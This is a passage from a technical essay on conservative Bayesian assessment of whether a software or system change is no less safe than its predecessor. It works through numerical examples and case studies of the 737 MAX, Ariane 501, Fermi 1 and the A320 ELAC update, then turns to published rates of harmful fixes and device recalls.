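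Salako and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car. The requirement, p_r, is at most one fatal accident in 100 million miles (10⁻⁸ per mile), about the rate for human drivers in the United States. The engineers aimed for a rate a hundred times lower, ε = 10⁻¹⁰, and the assessor has prior confidence θ = 0.9 that they achieved it. The car then drives n miles without a fatal accident. If its true rate is x, the probability of that record is (1 − x)ⁿ.

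The most pessimistic prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly ε and 10% just above p_r. Any lower rate than ε would make the clean record more probable for a good car and so strengthen the case for it. Any rate further above p_r would make a bad car easier to detect. The resulting confidence that the car meets the requirement is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p_r)ⁿ].

It starts at 90%, reaches 95% after 75.5 million miles and reaches 99% after 242 million.

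Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior allowing only these two values is a cautious reading of the evidence, and that the assessor's actual beliefs are only the few statements written down beforehand. They add that an answer is conservative only for the question asked. The worst case for the expected probability of failure on the first demand is a bad system that always fails, while the worst case for confidence in a requirement is a system that only just misses that requirement. Confidence of 95% therefore leaves open how dangerous the system might be in the other 5% of cases.

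Littlewood and colleagues proved that using beliefs about A as the prior for B gives results that are too optimistic once B has passed some tests, even if B is certainly no worse than A and the prior therefore looks cautious. Suppose A's pfd is equally likely to be one in 100 or one in 10,000. An assessor who uses the same prior for B, and sees B succeed 1,000 times, almost rules out the higher value, so B's expected pfd falls to about one in 10,000. But suppose B's pfd is one in 1,000 whenever A's is one in 100, and otherwise equals A's. B is then never worse than A, yet its expected pfd after the same 1,000 successes is about 3.6 in 10,000, because a system with a pfd of one in 1,000 is much more likely to pass those tests than one with a pfd of one in 100.

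### How a better record for A can lower confidence in B

An assessor comparing two systems needs beliefs about both probabilities of failure on demand (pfds) together. The simplest improvement claim is P(X_B ≤ X_A) = φ, where X_A and X_B are the pfds of systems A and B. This is weaker than unconditional improvement because the chance that B is no worse can vary with A's pfd.

Salako and colleagues applied the method to this weaker claim with φ = 0.95, again assuming 90% confidence that each system meets its goal of 10⁻¹⁰. They also assumed that no pfd could be below 10⁻¹⁵, because some hardware failures are unavoidable. The most pessimistic prior then contains four possibilities:

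| A's pfd | B's pfd | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (always fails) | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5% |
| just above 10⁻⁸ | just above 10⁻⁸ | 5% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 85% |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | just above 10⁻⁸ | 5% |

B is no worse than A in every row but the last, so the claim holds with probability 95%. Their formula gives the following confidence that B meets the requirement when B itself has not yet run:

| Demands that A has handled without failure | Lowest confidence in B |
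|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% |
| 1 | 89.5% |
| 12 million | 90.0% |
| 460 million | 94.1% |
| 10 billion | 86.2% |
| 30 billion | 45.8% |
| 100 billion | under 0.1% |

A's first success lowers confidence in B because it rules out the case where A always fails, and B was excellent in that case. Further successes make it less likely that A's pfd is just above 10⁻⁸, where B is also inadequate, so confidence in B rises. After about 460 million successes, A's record begins to favour a pfd of 10⁻¹⁵ over one of 10⁻¹⁰. Confidence in B then falls, because the pessimistic prior always pairs an almost perfect A with an inadequate B.

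The 5% doubt causes this because the weaker claim does not specify which cases the doubt applies to. The method can assign all of it to the cases in which A is almost perfect, and A's record then makes those cases more probable. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call the effect surprising but a necessary consequence of the stated assumptions. Few assessors will have a record of ten billion demands without a failure, so the limit of about 94% matters more than the eventual collapse.

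An assessor who ignores A's record when it is short is not necessarily being cautious. After one success by A, B needs about 81 million clean demands of its own to reach 95% confidence, compared with 75.5 million if the assessor knew nothing about A. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) showed that leaving out evidence is not necessarily cautious for records that omit the type of failure. The method guarantees the worst case only for the evidence included, and the missing details can make even that worst case too optimistic.

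In their 2026 study of winter and summer driving, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues still use the weaker claim. They combine 90% confidence that summer is no worse with 80% confidence that the car's pfd is at most one in 10,000 in each season. The required pfd is at most one in 1,000. With 200 clean summer scenarios, they report that confidence rises from 84.4% to about 89.9% as the number of clean winter scenarios grows from zero to 1,000, a gain they describe as levelling off. Putting the same beliefs into Salako and colleagues' formula gives only about 85% at 1,000 winter scenarios. Confidence then peaks at 86% after about 2,200 and falls to 76% by 10,000, but the study's curve stops at 1,000, so it does not show this decline.

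A similar reversal can happen with a single system if its successes are not independent. Salako and Muhammad (2026) allowed for some doubt about independence and found that confidence rose with clean results at first, but eventually fell towards zero. For example, a car may drive for a long time in easy conditions, which makes a long clean run fairly likely even if the car is not good enough. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes an especially troublesome possibility, a system slightly worse than required whose runs are perfectly correlated. Independence is therefore one of the assumptions that premise 3 has to cover.

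### An unlimited record under unconditional improvement

Unconditional improvement prevents the reversal caused by A's record, because the method can no longer pile the doubt onto the best versions of A. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues proved in 2022 that, as the number of failure-free demands on A grows without limit, the lowest possible confidence that B meets its requirement approaches

φ(1 − ε)^n_B / [φ(1 − ε)^n_B + (1 − φ)(1 − p_r)^n_B].

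Here n_B is the number of demands that B has handled, all without failure. As before, p_r is the required pfd, ε is the stricter engineering goal, and φ is the confidence in improvement.

The formula is the same as for a single system, with φ in place of θ. An unlimited clean record leaves no reasonable doubt that A meets its goal, so θ is no longer needed. At worst, A's pfd is exactly ε. B then has the same pfd with probability φ and a pfd just above p_r with probability 1 − φ. Each success by B multiplies the odds that its pfd is ε by (1 − ε)/(1 − p_r).

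Take φ = 0.95, with the same goal of 10⁻¹⁰ and requirement of 10⁻⁸. The alternative to using A's record is to rely on the prior confidence of 0.9 that B meets its goal. B then needs the following numbers of clean demands:

| Required confidence | With an unlimited clean record for A | Without A's record |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 75.5 million |
| 99% | 167 million | 242 million |
| 99.9% | 400 million | 476 million |

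A's record saves about 75.5 million demands in every row. In effect, it raises B's starting confidence from 90% to 95%, and any further increase depends on B's own record. If each demand is a mile, the fleet of 100 cars in the RAND calculation would save about three and a half years of driving and still need more than seven and a half years to reach 99% confidence.

A's record cannot raise the guaranteed confidence in B above φ. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that if a regulator requires 95% confidence and φ is 0.95, A's record could in theory replace testing of B altogether. If the regulator requires 99%, no record for A is long enough, because the remaining 5% is doubt about the change.

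The method helps only if φ is higher than θ, meaning that the assessor trusts the change more than the new system by itself. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues expect this to be common for systems that use machine learning, because they think an extra safety channel rarely does harm, but it is fairly common for a learned system to fail more often than one would like.

The expected pfd can be large even with 95% confidence. If B might always fail in the other 5% of cases, the expected pfd before B's first demand could be as high as 5%, however long A has run. After B succeeds on 1,000 demands, the expected pfd is at most about two in 100,000. Early experience with B therefore limits this risk much more than any further experience with A, which is one reason to release B in stages.

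The theorem gives only the limit as the record grows indefinitely, but a simpler bound follows directly from unconditional improvement and applies to a record of any length. Before B has run, confidence that B meets the requirement is at least φ times the confidence that A meets it. With φ = 0.95, if A has handled 75.5 million demands without failure, confidence in A is 95%, so confidence in B is at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. That is barely above the assessor's prior confidence in B. With 242 million demands, the bound is about 94%, which gives most of the possible benefit.

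In 2022 the researchers planned to publish the complete solution for finite records, together with results on the chance that B survives a long period without an accident. No complete solution seems to have appeared by August 2026, though there has been progress on related problems. Salako and Muhammad's 2025 work gives an explicit formula for the chance of surviving a given number of future demands, but for one system only. According to their 2026 paper, in 2024 Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini combined experience from before a change with prior confidence that the software has no faults. They found that this can support stronger claims when there is little experience since the change.

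### New faults of a fixed size

The theorem depends on the assumption that φ is the same for every possible pfd of A. Ordinary repairs can violate this assumption, because a very safe system has few failures left to remove. The following example, which is not from the published work, shows how misleading φ can be in that case.

Suppose every change to a certain kind of system removes half of the old version's failures, but one change in ten also adds a fault of size d = 10⁻⁵, meaning that it causes failure on one demand in 100,000. Most systems of this kind have a pfd of about one in 1,000, so even a change that adds the fault reduces their pfd from 100 to 51 in 100,000. Someone who compared 1,000 pairs of versions would find the new one safer every time and might set φ close to 1.

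When the same kind of change is made to a system with a pfd of one in a million, the repair removes half of that, but in one change in ten a new fault adds ten in a million and makes B about ten times worse than A. φ is therefore 0.9. A new fault that adds more than A's entire pfd always makes B worse than A, so a value of φ taken from ordinary systems is too high for very safe ones. A's long clean record makes the problem worse because it is evidence that A is one of the very safe systems. An assessor who entered φ = 1 in the theorem would claim certainty that B is no worse than A when the evidence supports only 90% confidence.

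The best reply is to use the stricter φ, the probability that the change added no new failure at all. If the conditions are no harsher, the probability that B is no worse than A is at least φ for every value of A's pfd, so the theorem's formula still gives a safe minimum.

Counting every new fault lowers φ in the example from nearly 1 to 0.9, even for ordinary systems that the change almost always improves. It is also stricter than the requirement, since a fault much smaller than p_r would make B worse than A but still good enough. An assessor could ignore such faults if there were a way to recognise them. But when p_r is 10⁻⁸, showing by testing alone that a fault is small enough would take about 300 million demands without a failure, so it is safer to count every new fault.

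It also affects which evidence the assessor needs. A history of overall failure rates before and after each change can't supply this φ, because improvements elsewhere hide the new faults. The history has to record regressions, including those in versions that were better overall. Even then, regressions may be more or less common in very safe systems than in ordinary ones. A very safe system may have had unusually careful developers, who would also make fewer mistakes when changing it, but its safety may also depend on many special precautions, any of which a change could upset.

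## Four changes in which a premise was false

Accident investigators can read the design documents and test records that developers usually keep private, so their reports are among the few places where an outsider can see how a change went wrong. In each of the four cases below, investigators traced the harm to a change that its makers had thought was safe, though in one case the finding was only provisional.

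### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX from the 737 Next Generation, an airliner in service since the 1990s. The MAX has larger engines, mounted further forward and higher. When the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) is already high, these engines tend to push the nose up further. To make the MAX handle like its predecessor and meet the rules on how the controls must feel near a stall, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the flaps were retracted and the autopilot was off, MCAS could tilt the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

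The first version of MCAS acted only when the angle of attack and the g-force were both high, and it moved the stabilizer by at most about 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then revealed handling problems at low speed too. In 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition, because a slow aircraft can approach a stall without much g-force. MCAS now relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft has two. It could also act again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it, so the limit applied to each activation and not to the total movement.

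Boeing's argument that this was safe depended on how pilots would respond. American certification rules allow a single failure to cause an effect rated "major", but not a catastrophe. Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight "major", which allowed the system to rely on one sensor. Boeing chose that rating because it assumed that pilots would notice the nose dropping and correct it within about four seconds. If the movement continued, it assumed they would follow a procedure that 737 pilots already knew and switch off the stabilizer's motor.

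Premise 2, that the change adds no new way to fail, was false. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped any automatic nose-down movement of the stabilizer. Boeing designed MCAS to bypass this cutoff because pilots would normally be pulling back in the manoeuvres MCAS was meant for. A faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down even while the pilot was pulling back.

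The assumption about pilots in premise 3 was also false, and Boeing had evidence against it. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the US House transportation committee, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing later gave MCAS more authority. The later version moved the stabilizer at about 0.27 degrees per second, so a pilot who reacted in four seconds had about 1.1 degrees to undo, and one who took ten seconds had the full 2.5.

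On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The crew faced a false stall warning and conflicting readings of speed and altitude while MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false sensor reading led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which killed 157. By then Boeing had reminded pilots of the procedure, and the Ethiopian crew switched the motor off. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabilizer by hand, and they switched the motor on again.

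In its 2019 report on the Lion Air crash, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were incorrect, even though they were consistent with industry guidelines. Following those guidelines was therefore poor evidence that the assumptions were true of this system.

A simulator test of a sensor failure, with ordinary airline pilots at the controls, could have exposed both errors, because it would have tested the design and the four-second assumption together. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019) reports that Boeing's tests moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor failure that might cause this. The test pilots therefore never had to deal with the accompanying alerts.

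Boeing had another opportunity to reconsider the hazard rating when it increased MCAS's authority, since the rating depended on how far the system could move the stabilizer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, found in 2019 that Boeing had not updated some certification documents after changes to MCAS. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had also received information about MCAS in fragments, which made the system's effects hard to recognise. The revised MCAS that regulators eventually approved compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors, which the aircraft had always carried, and acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high.

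### Ariane 5 flight 501

In this case, a new European rocket, Ariane 5, reused the inertial reference system of the smaller Ariane 4, with essentially the same software. The system measures the rocket's movement and orientation and sends the results to the main computer, which steers the rocket. Ariane 5 carried two identical units, one active and one on standby.

The software's good record on Ariane 4 was a reason to leave it alone. Engineers had also examined one of its weaknesses. At several points, the program converted a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. A larger value would cause an error and stop the processor. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found in its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), that the engineers had identified seven variables at risk and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on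 the processor, reasoning that these values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin.

One of the three unprotected variables was related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. The margin was real on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 followed a different early flight path and gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast. Premise 4, that B works in conditions no harsher than A's, was therefore false. The board found no evidence that anyone had used flight-path data to analyse the unprotected variables. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the system's specification.

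The calculation that failed had no use during Ariane 5's flight. It was part of a routine for aligning the system before launch, which Ariane 4 kept running for a short time after lift-off so that controllers could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need this. Its developers kept the feature for commonality with Ariane 4, apparently because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well. Reusing software unmodified because of its record means keeping everything it does, including tasks that no longer have a purpose.

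The first Ariane 5 lifted off on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, describes the flight as normal for the first 36 seconds. Then the horizontal value exceeded the limit and the standby unit shut down. The active unit did the same 72 milliseconds later. It sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply, broke up under the aerodynamic load and exploded, destroying the four scientific satellites on board.

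The standby unit gave no protection because both units ran the same program on the same flight. The designers had treated any such error as a sign of a random hardware fault, in which case it is sensible to shut down one unit and rely on the other. But a fault in the program affects both units at once. The two shutdown channels that read one temperature sensor involved the same mistake, except that they shared a sensor instead of a program.

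A test of the real inertial unit with a simulated Ariane 5 flight path could have caught the error. The project's system-level simulations used that flight path, but with a computer model in place of the real units, which the engineers considered already qualified. After the accident, according to btw.media, investigators ran the software with the flight's actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. More flights on Ariane 4 could not have revealed the error, because its flight path kept the value well below 32,767 and so gave no evidence about what happens above that limit.

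### The Fermi 1 reactor

Fermi 1 was an experimental reactor in Michigan, cooled by liquid sodium. A cone at the bottom of its vessel, beneath the fuel, guided the flow of sodium. The cone was also meant to spread out the falling fuel if the core melted, because fuel that collected in one place might restart the chain reaction. During construction, the builders covered the cone with zirconium plates to help it withstand molten fuel. Histories of the plant usually attribute this late addition to pressure from the government's reactor safety advisers.

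The plates had no moving parts and no connection to the controls, and they were needed only after the core had begun to melt. Someone could naturally have assumed that they would be useless at worst.

On 5 October 1966, while operators were raising the power, a plate that had come loose in the flowing sodium blocked the coolant inlets of some fuel assemblies. Fuel in two assemblies partly melted. After unusual readings and radiation alarms, the operators shut the reactor down by hand. Nobody was hurt, and there was no abnormal release of radiation outside the plant. Engineers took more than a year to find and identify the plate, and the reactor did not restart until 1970.

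Premise 2 was false because the plates had created a new way for the core to overheat. The case tests the belief that added protection cannot do harm. It does not test whether an old version's record can carry over, because Fermi 1 had no long record of operation without the plates.

That belief depends on the original part working exactly as before. An independent monitor that can only watch and order a shutdown may come close to meeting this condition. The plates did not, because they sat in the flow of sodium that cooled the fuel. Their connection to the rest of the reactor was physical, not electrical or logical, so a wiring diagram would not have shown it.

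Fermi 1 also shows that "no less safe" depends on which harm an assessor counts. Let m be the yearly chance that the core melts for other reasons and l the chance that a loose plate causes melting. The plates do nothing to prevent melting, so they raise its chance from m to about m + l. They can compensate only by making a meltdown less severe. Let h be the harm done by a limited meltdown, H the harm done by one that restarts the chain reaction, and s the share of meltdowns in which the plates prevent a restart. The plates reduce the expected harm if

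m · s · (H − h) > l · h.

With invented figures of one in 1,000 for m, one in ten for s and one in 100 for l, the plates make melting eleven times as likely. If a restart would be 1,000 times as harmful as a limited meltdown, the left side is about 0.1h and the right side 0.01h, so the plates are still worth having. If a restart would be only 50 times as harmful, the left side falls to about 0.005h and the plates do more harm than good. Someone defending the plates would have to make this comparison, which requires an estimate of l. An assessor who believes that added protection cannot do harm has in effect set l to zero.

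The accident is consistent with the judgment of Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues that such errors are rare, and it shows where to look for them. Engineers could have tested the plates and their fastenings in fast-flowing liquid for long enough to see whether they held. They could also have asked where each added part would go if it came off. Designers of later sodium-cooled reactors gave each fuel assembly several inlet holes facing different ways, so that one loose object could not cover them all.

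### The Airbus A320 flight-control software

In the A320 family of airliners, elevator aileron computers (ELACs) move the control surfaces for pitch and roll. Airbus developed a new software standard for them, L104, which its *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) presents as a way to reduce the threat of losing control in flight. The A320's computers normally stop pilots from exceeding limits such as a safe angle of attack, but some equipment failures used to disable these protections. L104 kept them available after certain double failures. It also limited how far pilots could raise the nose in one of the aircraft's degraded control modes.

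Airbus has not published its safety analysis of L104, so the reasons for thinking it safe are partly inferred. The new functions addressed known hazards, and the existing computers could run them. Designers of aircraft electronics had also dealt with radiation for decades. A single particle from space can change one bit in a computer's memory, which may turn a small number into a large one. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) points out that aircraft designers rely mainly on redundancy, such as three channels that perform the same calculation and vote on the result. They can also add protection in the software, and regulators and industry bodies have long published guidance on this.

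On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet, in smooth, clear air, when its nose suddenly dropped. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, reproduced in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), the aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa. The French investigators at BEA report in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* that the movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. They think it probably occurred as control passed from one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) to another.

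Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. In an alert to operators that day, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), the company traced the weakness to one type of ELAC running L104. It warned that, in the worst case, the elevator might move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure. Operators had to return to the previous standard, L103+, before the next flight. European and American regulators made this compulsory at once, allowing only short flights without passengers to a place where the work could be done.

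FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reported that half the world's A320-family fleet was affected. Airbus (2025) counted about 6,000 aircraft and had fewer than 100 left to modify by 1 December. The work was quick because many of the computers only needed the old software reloaded, but this also removed the protections L104 had added.

If Airbus is right, premise 2 was false. In its alert, the company limits the weakness to L104 and clears every earlier standard for the same type of computer, so the new software might fail under data corruption that the old software could withstand. The official documents are more cautious about whether this weakness caused the drop over the Gulf. The NTSB calls the software's design a "possible contributing factor", and its investigation was still open when Daniels wrote in May 2026. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Airworthiness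 Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, still describes a malfunction of the computer in the same terms and keeps the ban on L104. The regression could be real even if something else caused this incident, but the public evidence for it is Airbus's own statement.

No one has published an explanation of why the new software is more vulnerable. Daniels suspects that L104 introduced functions that the other channels did not cross-check and that the software itself did not protect well enough, but he calls this a guess. *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (Spriggs, 2025) reproduces a message in which Ladkin considers two possibilities. The computers supplied with L104 might differ physically from the older ones, or the new program might respond to a condition that corrupted data can create. The first possibility fits poorly with Airbus's instructions, which let many operators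 keep the same computers and change only the software.

Normal regression testing could easily miss this kind of fault. If engineers fed both versions the same sensor readings, L104 might behave correctly every time, because the failure also requires a changed bit inside the machine. A test can reveal the fault only if the engineers treat such corruption as part of the demand. They could change bits in the memory of both versions, or expose the hardware running each version to a particle beam, and compare what the elevators do.

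Engineers can also list the data whose corruption would be dangerous and check that each item is protected. Daniels helped do this for the landing gear of the Airbus A380. His team kept three copies of each critical value, one of them inverted, so that the program could detect a damaged copy and restore it from another. After an update, engineers could focus this kind of inspection on data that the old version did not have.

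### Where the errors lay

| Case | Error in the change | False assumption | Had anyone written the assumption down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | One faulty sensor could push the nose down against the pilot's pull | Pilots would respond within about four seconds | Yes |
| Ariane 501 | None in the software, which was almost unchanged | The horizontal value would stay within range | Yes, but outside reviewers were unlikely to find it |
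| Fermi 1 | The plates could come loose in the coolant | The plates would stay attached | Not known |
| A320 | Corrupted data could move the elevator (Airbus's account) | Not public | Not public |

The two errors in the 737 MAX depended on each other. Boeing accepted a design that relied on one sensor because it assumed pilots would cope if the sensor failed. If the assumption had been true, the design would still have had a new way to fail, but probably not a deadly one. A second sensor would have made the pilots' reaction time matter much less.

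Ariane 501 is the clearest example of an assumption error. The unprotected conversion in the inertial system's software was already present on Ariane 4, so it was not a design error in the change, in the sense used here. The inquiry blamed specification and design errors in that software, which is a fair description of the conversion itself. The developers needed to compare the old and new flight paths. Running the old and new software side by side would have revealed nothing, since both would have failed on the same inputs.

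Fermi 1 was a design error, and the only assumption behind it may have been so obvious that no one stated it. Some accounts say the plates were not on the plant's drawings, which would help explain why engineers took so long to recognise the piece of metal they found. The A320 case also looks like a design error, but that classification could change when the NTSB finishes its work. If Airbus's analysts relied on a statement about radiation that was true of L103+ but false of L104, there was also an assumption error.

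Writing an assumption down did not prevent either of the accidents for which the record is clear. Boeing recorded both the expected reaction time and the simulator result that contradicted it, but did not change the hazard rating. Partners at several levels of the Ariane project had agreed to leave the three variables unprotected, but the source code did not refer to their reasons. The inquiry board thought the volume of documents had unintentionally hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. Both projects needed someone who would recheck the assumption when the conditions behind it changed and who had the authority to reopen the decision.

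These four cases are known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often updates do harm. Accident reports do not count the changes that caused no trouble, so the four could be out of 40 changes or 40,000. The reports also leave out false assumptions that did no damage. Boeing's four-second assumption was based on guidelines that also applied to other aircraft, whose pilots may often have taken longer without an accident resulting.

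The checks suggested here also rely on hindsight. Investigators knew which sensor, variable or metal plate to examine, but the developers had to choose among thousands. Beforehand, a test that would have caught one of these errors may have looked no more urgent than hundreds that would have found nothing.

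## How often changes meant as improvements do harm

To estimate φ, an assessor needs to know how many comparable changes developers have made and how many of those did harm. Accident reports give neither count. Most published figures come from tracing failures back to their causes, but someone deciding whether to approve a change needs to know how likely that change is to cause a failure.

### Failures traced back to changes

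The US Food and Drug Administration's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) attributes 242 of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998, or 7.7%, to software failures. In 192 of those cases, or 79%, the manufacturer had introduced the defect while changing the software after the device went on sale.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found a much smaller share in industrial control systems. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) keeps the incident analysis from its first edition in 1995. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, 44% of the 34 incidents resulted mainly from an inadequate specification and 20% from changes after commissioning, which implies that changes caused seven incidents. Design and implementation accounted for 15%, as did operation and maintenance, and installation and commissioning accounted for 6%. Even if the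 34 incidents were a random sample, the true share due to changes could be anywhere from about 10% to 37%. HSE also assigned each incident a single primary cause, so it could have counted a badly specified modification under either specification or changes after commissioning.

The two shares may differ only because manufacturers changed medical software more often than plant operators changed their control systems. Neither source gives the number of changes, and without it the shares are very weak evidence about φ.

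### From a share of failures to a rate per change

It is tempting to read the FDA's 79% as a sign that changes are dangerous. But it is the share of software recalls that changes caused, whereas φ depends on the share of changes that cause trouble. If F is the number of failures, s the share of them due to changes and C the number of changes, then

harmful changes per change made = s · F / C.

The FDA's analysis gives s · F, which is 192, but not C. The following values of C are invented:

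| Changes released (invented) | Share of software recalls due to changes | Share of changes that led to a recall |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 79% | 9.6% |
| 20,000 | 79% | 0.96% |
| 200,000 | 79% | 0.096% |

All three rows fit the FDA's data equally well, although the last column varies by a factor of 100. Suppose manufacturers also launched 1,000 devices with entirely new software in the same period (another invented figure). The other 50 software recalls would then mean that 5% of new programs led to a recall. If there were 20,000 changes, a change would be about one-fifth as likely as a new program to lead to a recall, even though changes caused nearly four-fifths of the recalls. If there were 2,000, a change would be about twice as likely as a new program to lead to one.

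The same mistake can make changes look safer than they are. If the plants behind HSE's 20% figure had made only 35 changes between them, one change in five would have caused an incident.

Even a correct recall rate would not equal the residual doubt, 1 − φ. A recalled device had a defect, but its previous version may have been worse, and counting such recalls makes the rate too high. The rate also omits harmful changes that nobody notices or that the manufacturer repairs in the next version without a recall, which makes it too low. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

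### Rates for software repairs

In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011) sampled fixes for bugs found after release in four large operating systems: Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial system that had been in development for 12 years. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and had affected users. Among the common bug types, concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with one another, had the highest share of incorrect fixes, at 39%.

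If every incorrect fix made the system worse, these rates would put φ between about 76% and 85%. That is probably too pessimistic, since an incorrect fix may only leave part of the old bug in place, which makes the new version no worse than the old one. Linux developers have a stricter procedure for security flaws than for ordinary bugs, yet *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) shows that they still release incomplete fixes. An incomplete fix is serious if users believe the flaw is gone, but it is not a regression. On the other hand, the words "at least" mean that the count probably missed some incorrect fixes.

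Capers Jones, who has studied software quality for decades, says that roughly 7% of repairs add a new defect, rising above 20% in very complex and poorly structured applications (quoted in the blog post *Incorrect bug fixes*, 2011). Because he counts only new defects, his figure is closer to what the stricter φ requires, the probability that a change added no new failure. It suggests about 93% for ordinary software and under 80% for the worst. Wu, who builds tools for checking repairs to the Linux kernel, says about 6% of patches are incorrect. Some of those add new security flaws and others leave the original one partly open, so the share that adds a flaw must be below 6%.

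These rates are all well above the φ of one half that Littlewood and colleagues suggested as a floor, and all well below 99%. None of them comes from safety-critical software, where engineers usually review and test changes more thoroughly. It is reasonable to expect fewer bad changes there, but how many fewer is a guess.

Yin and colleagues also found that 27% of the incorrect fixes came from developers who had never worked on the files involved. Such newcomers are plausibly more likely to get a fix wrong, but the 27% alone does not show this. If they also made 27% of the correct fixes, they would be as reliable as everyone else. The FDA figure has the same limitation, but for changes rather than developers. The 39% for concurrency bugs does not have this limitation, because it is a share of attempted fixes.

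### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) covers 878 devices that reached the American market between 1997 and March 2024, and sorts 162 recalls by the root cause recorded in the FDA's database. Software design was the cause of 68 recalls, and 37 were still under investigation. Only seven were coded as software changes, of which four were for a change to the design and three for poor control of changes.

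Those seven recalls are about 9% of the 75 with any software code. The share is similar for other medical devices that came to market by the same route, at about 8% (283 of 3,715). Both shares are far below the 79% from the 1990s, but they were measured differently, so the drop doesn't show that changes have become safer. The earlier analysis classified defects by when they entered the software, while the newer codes record the kind of mistake, mostly as judged by the manufacturer. A design mistake that an engineer makes while writing an update could naturally be coded as "software design". For AI-enabled devices, the true share of software recalls due to changes could therefore be anything from 9% to 100%.

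Other researchers have counted how many devices had a recall at all:

- Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found recalls for 43 of 903 devices (4.8%) by August 2024.
- *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports 113 recalls involving 40 devices (5.8%), with software problems behind 85 of the recalls.
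- *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers 950 devices, of which 60 had recalls, or 6.3%, according to MedTech Dive.

These rates are per device, and one device may have had no updates or dozens. They are more informative about claims of substantial equivalence, which most AI-enabled devices rely on to reach the American market. Roughly one device in twenty later had a recall. This doesn't measure how many equivalence claims were false, because the older device used for comparison may have had the same defect or a worse one.

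The timing of a recall may suggest whether a defect was original or introduced later, but it can't establish which. MedTech Dive reports that about 43% of the recalls took place within a year of authorisation, when a device has had little time to receive updates. But manufacturers can release an update in the first month, and an original defect can stay hidden for years. Separating original defects from later ones would require the version history of each recalled device.

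### How often the analysis is wrong

A change can also do harm because the safety analysis relied on a false assumption. The most common problem that Ren and colleagues found in recalled AI devices looks like an example. For 12 of the 43 devices, there were reports that people had not used the device as the manufacturer expected. Any analysis that assumed correct use would have been wrong about those users, however good the software was.

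Even mathematical proof, the most rigorous form of analysis available for software, depends on assumptions. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems whose developers had proved that important parts of the code met their specifications. By reading and testing the code, they found 16 bugs, including some that crashed servers or gave users wrong results. The bugs arose where the proofs' assumptions were false, mostly at the boundary between the proved code and the ordinary code around it. Three research systems are too few to estimate a rate, but the location of the bugs suggests that an assessor who sees a proof should still have doubts, mostly about its assumptions.

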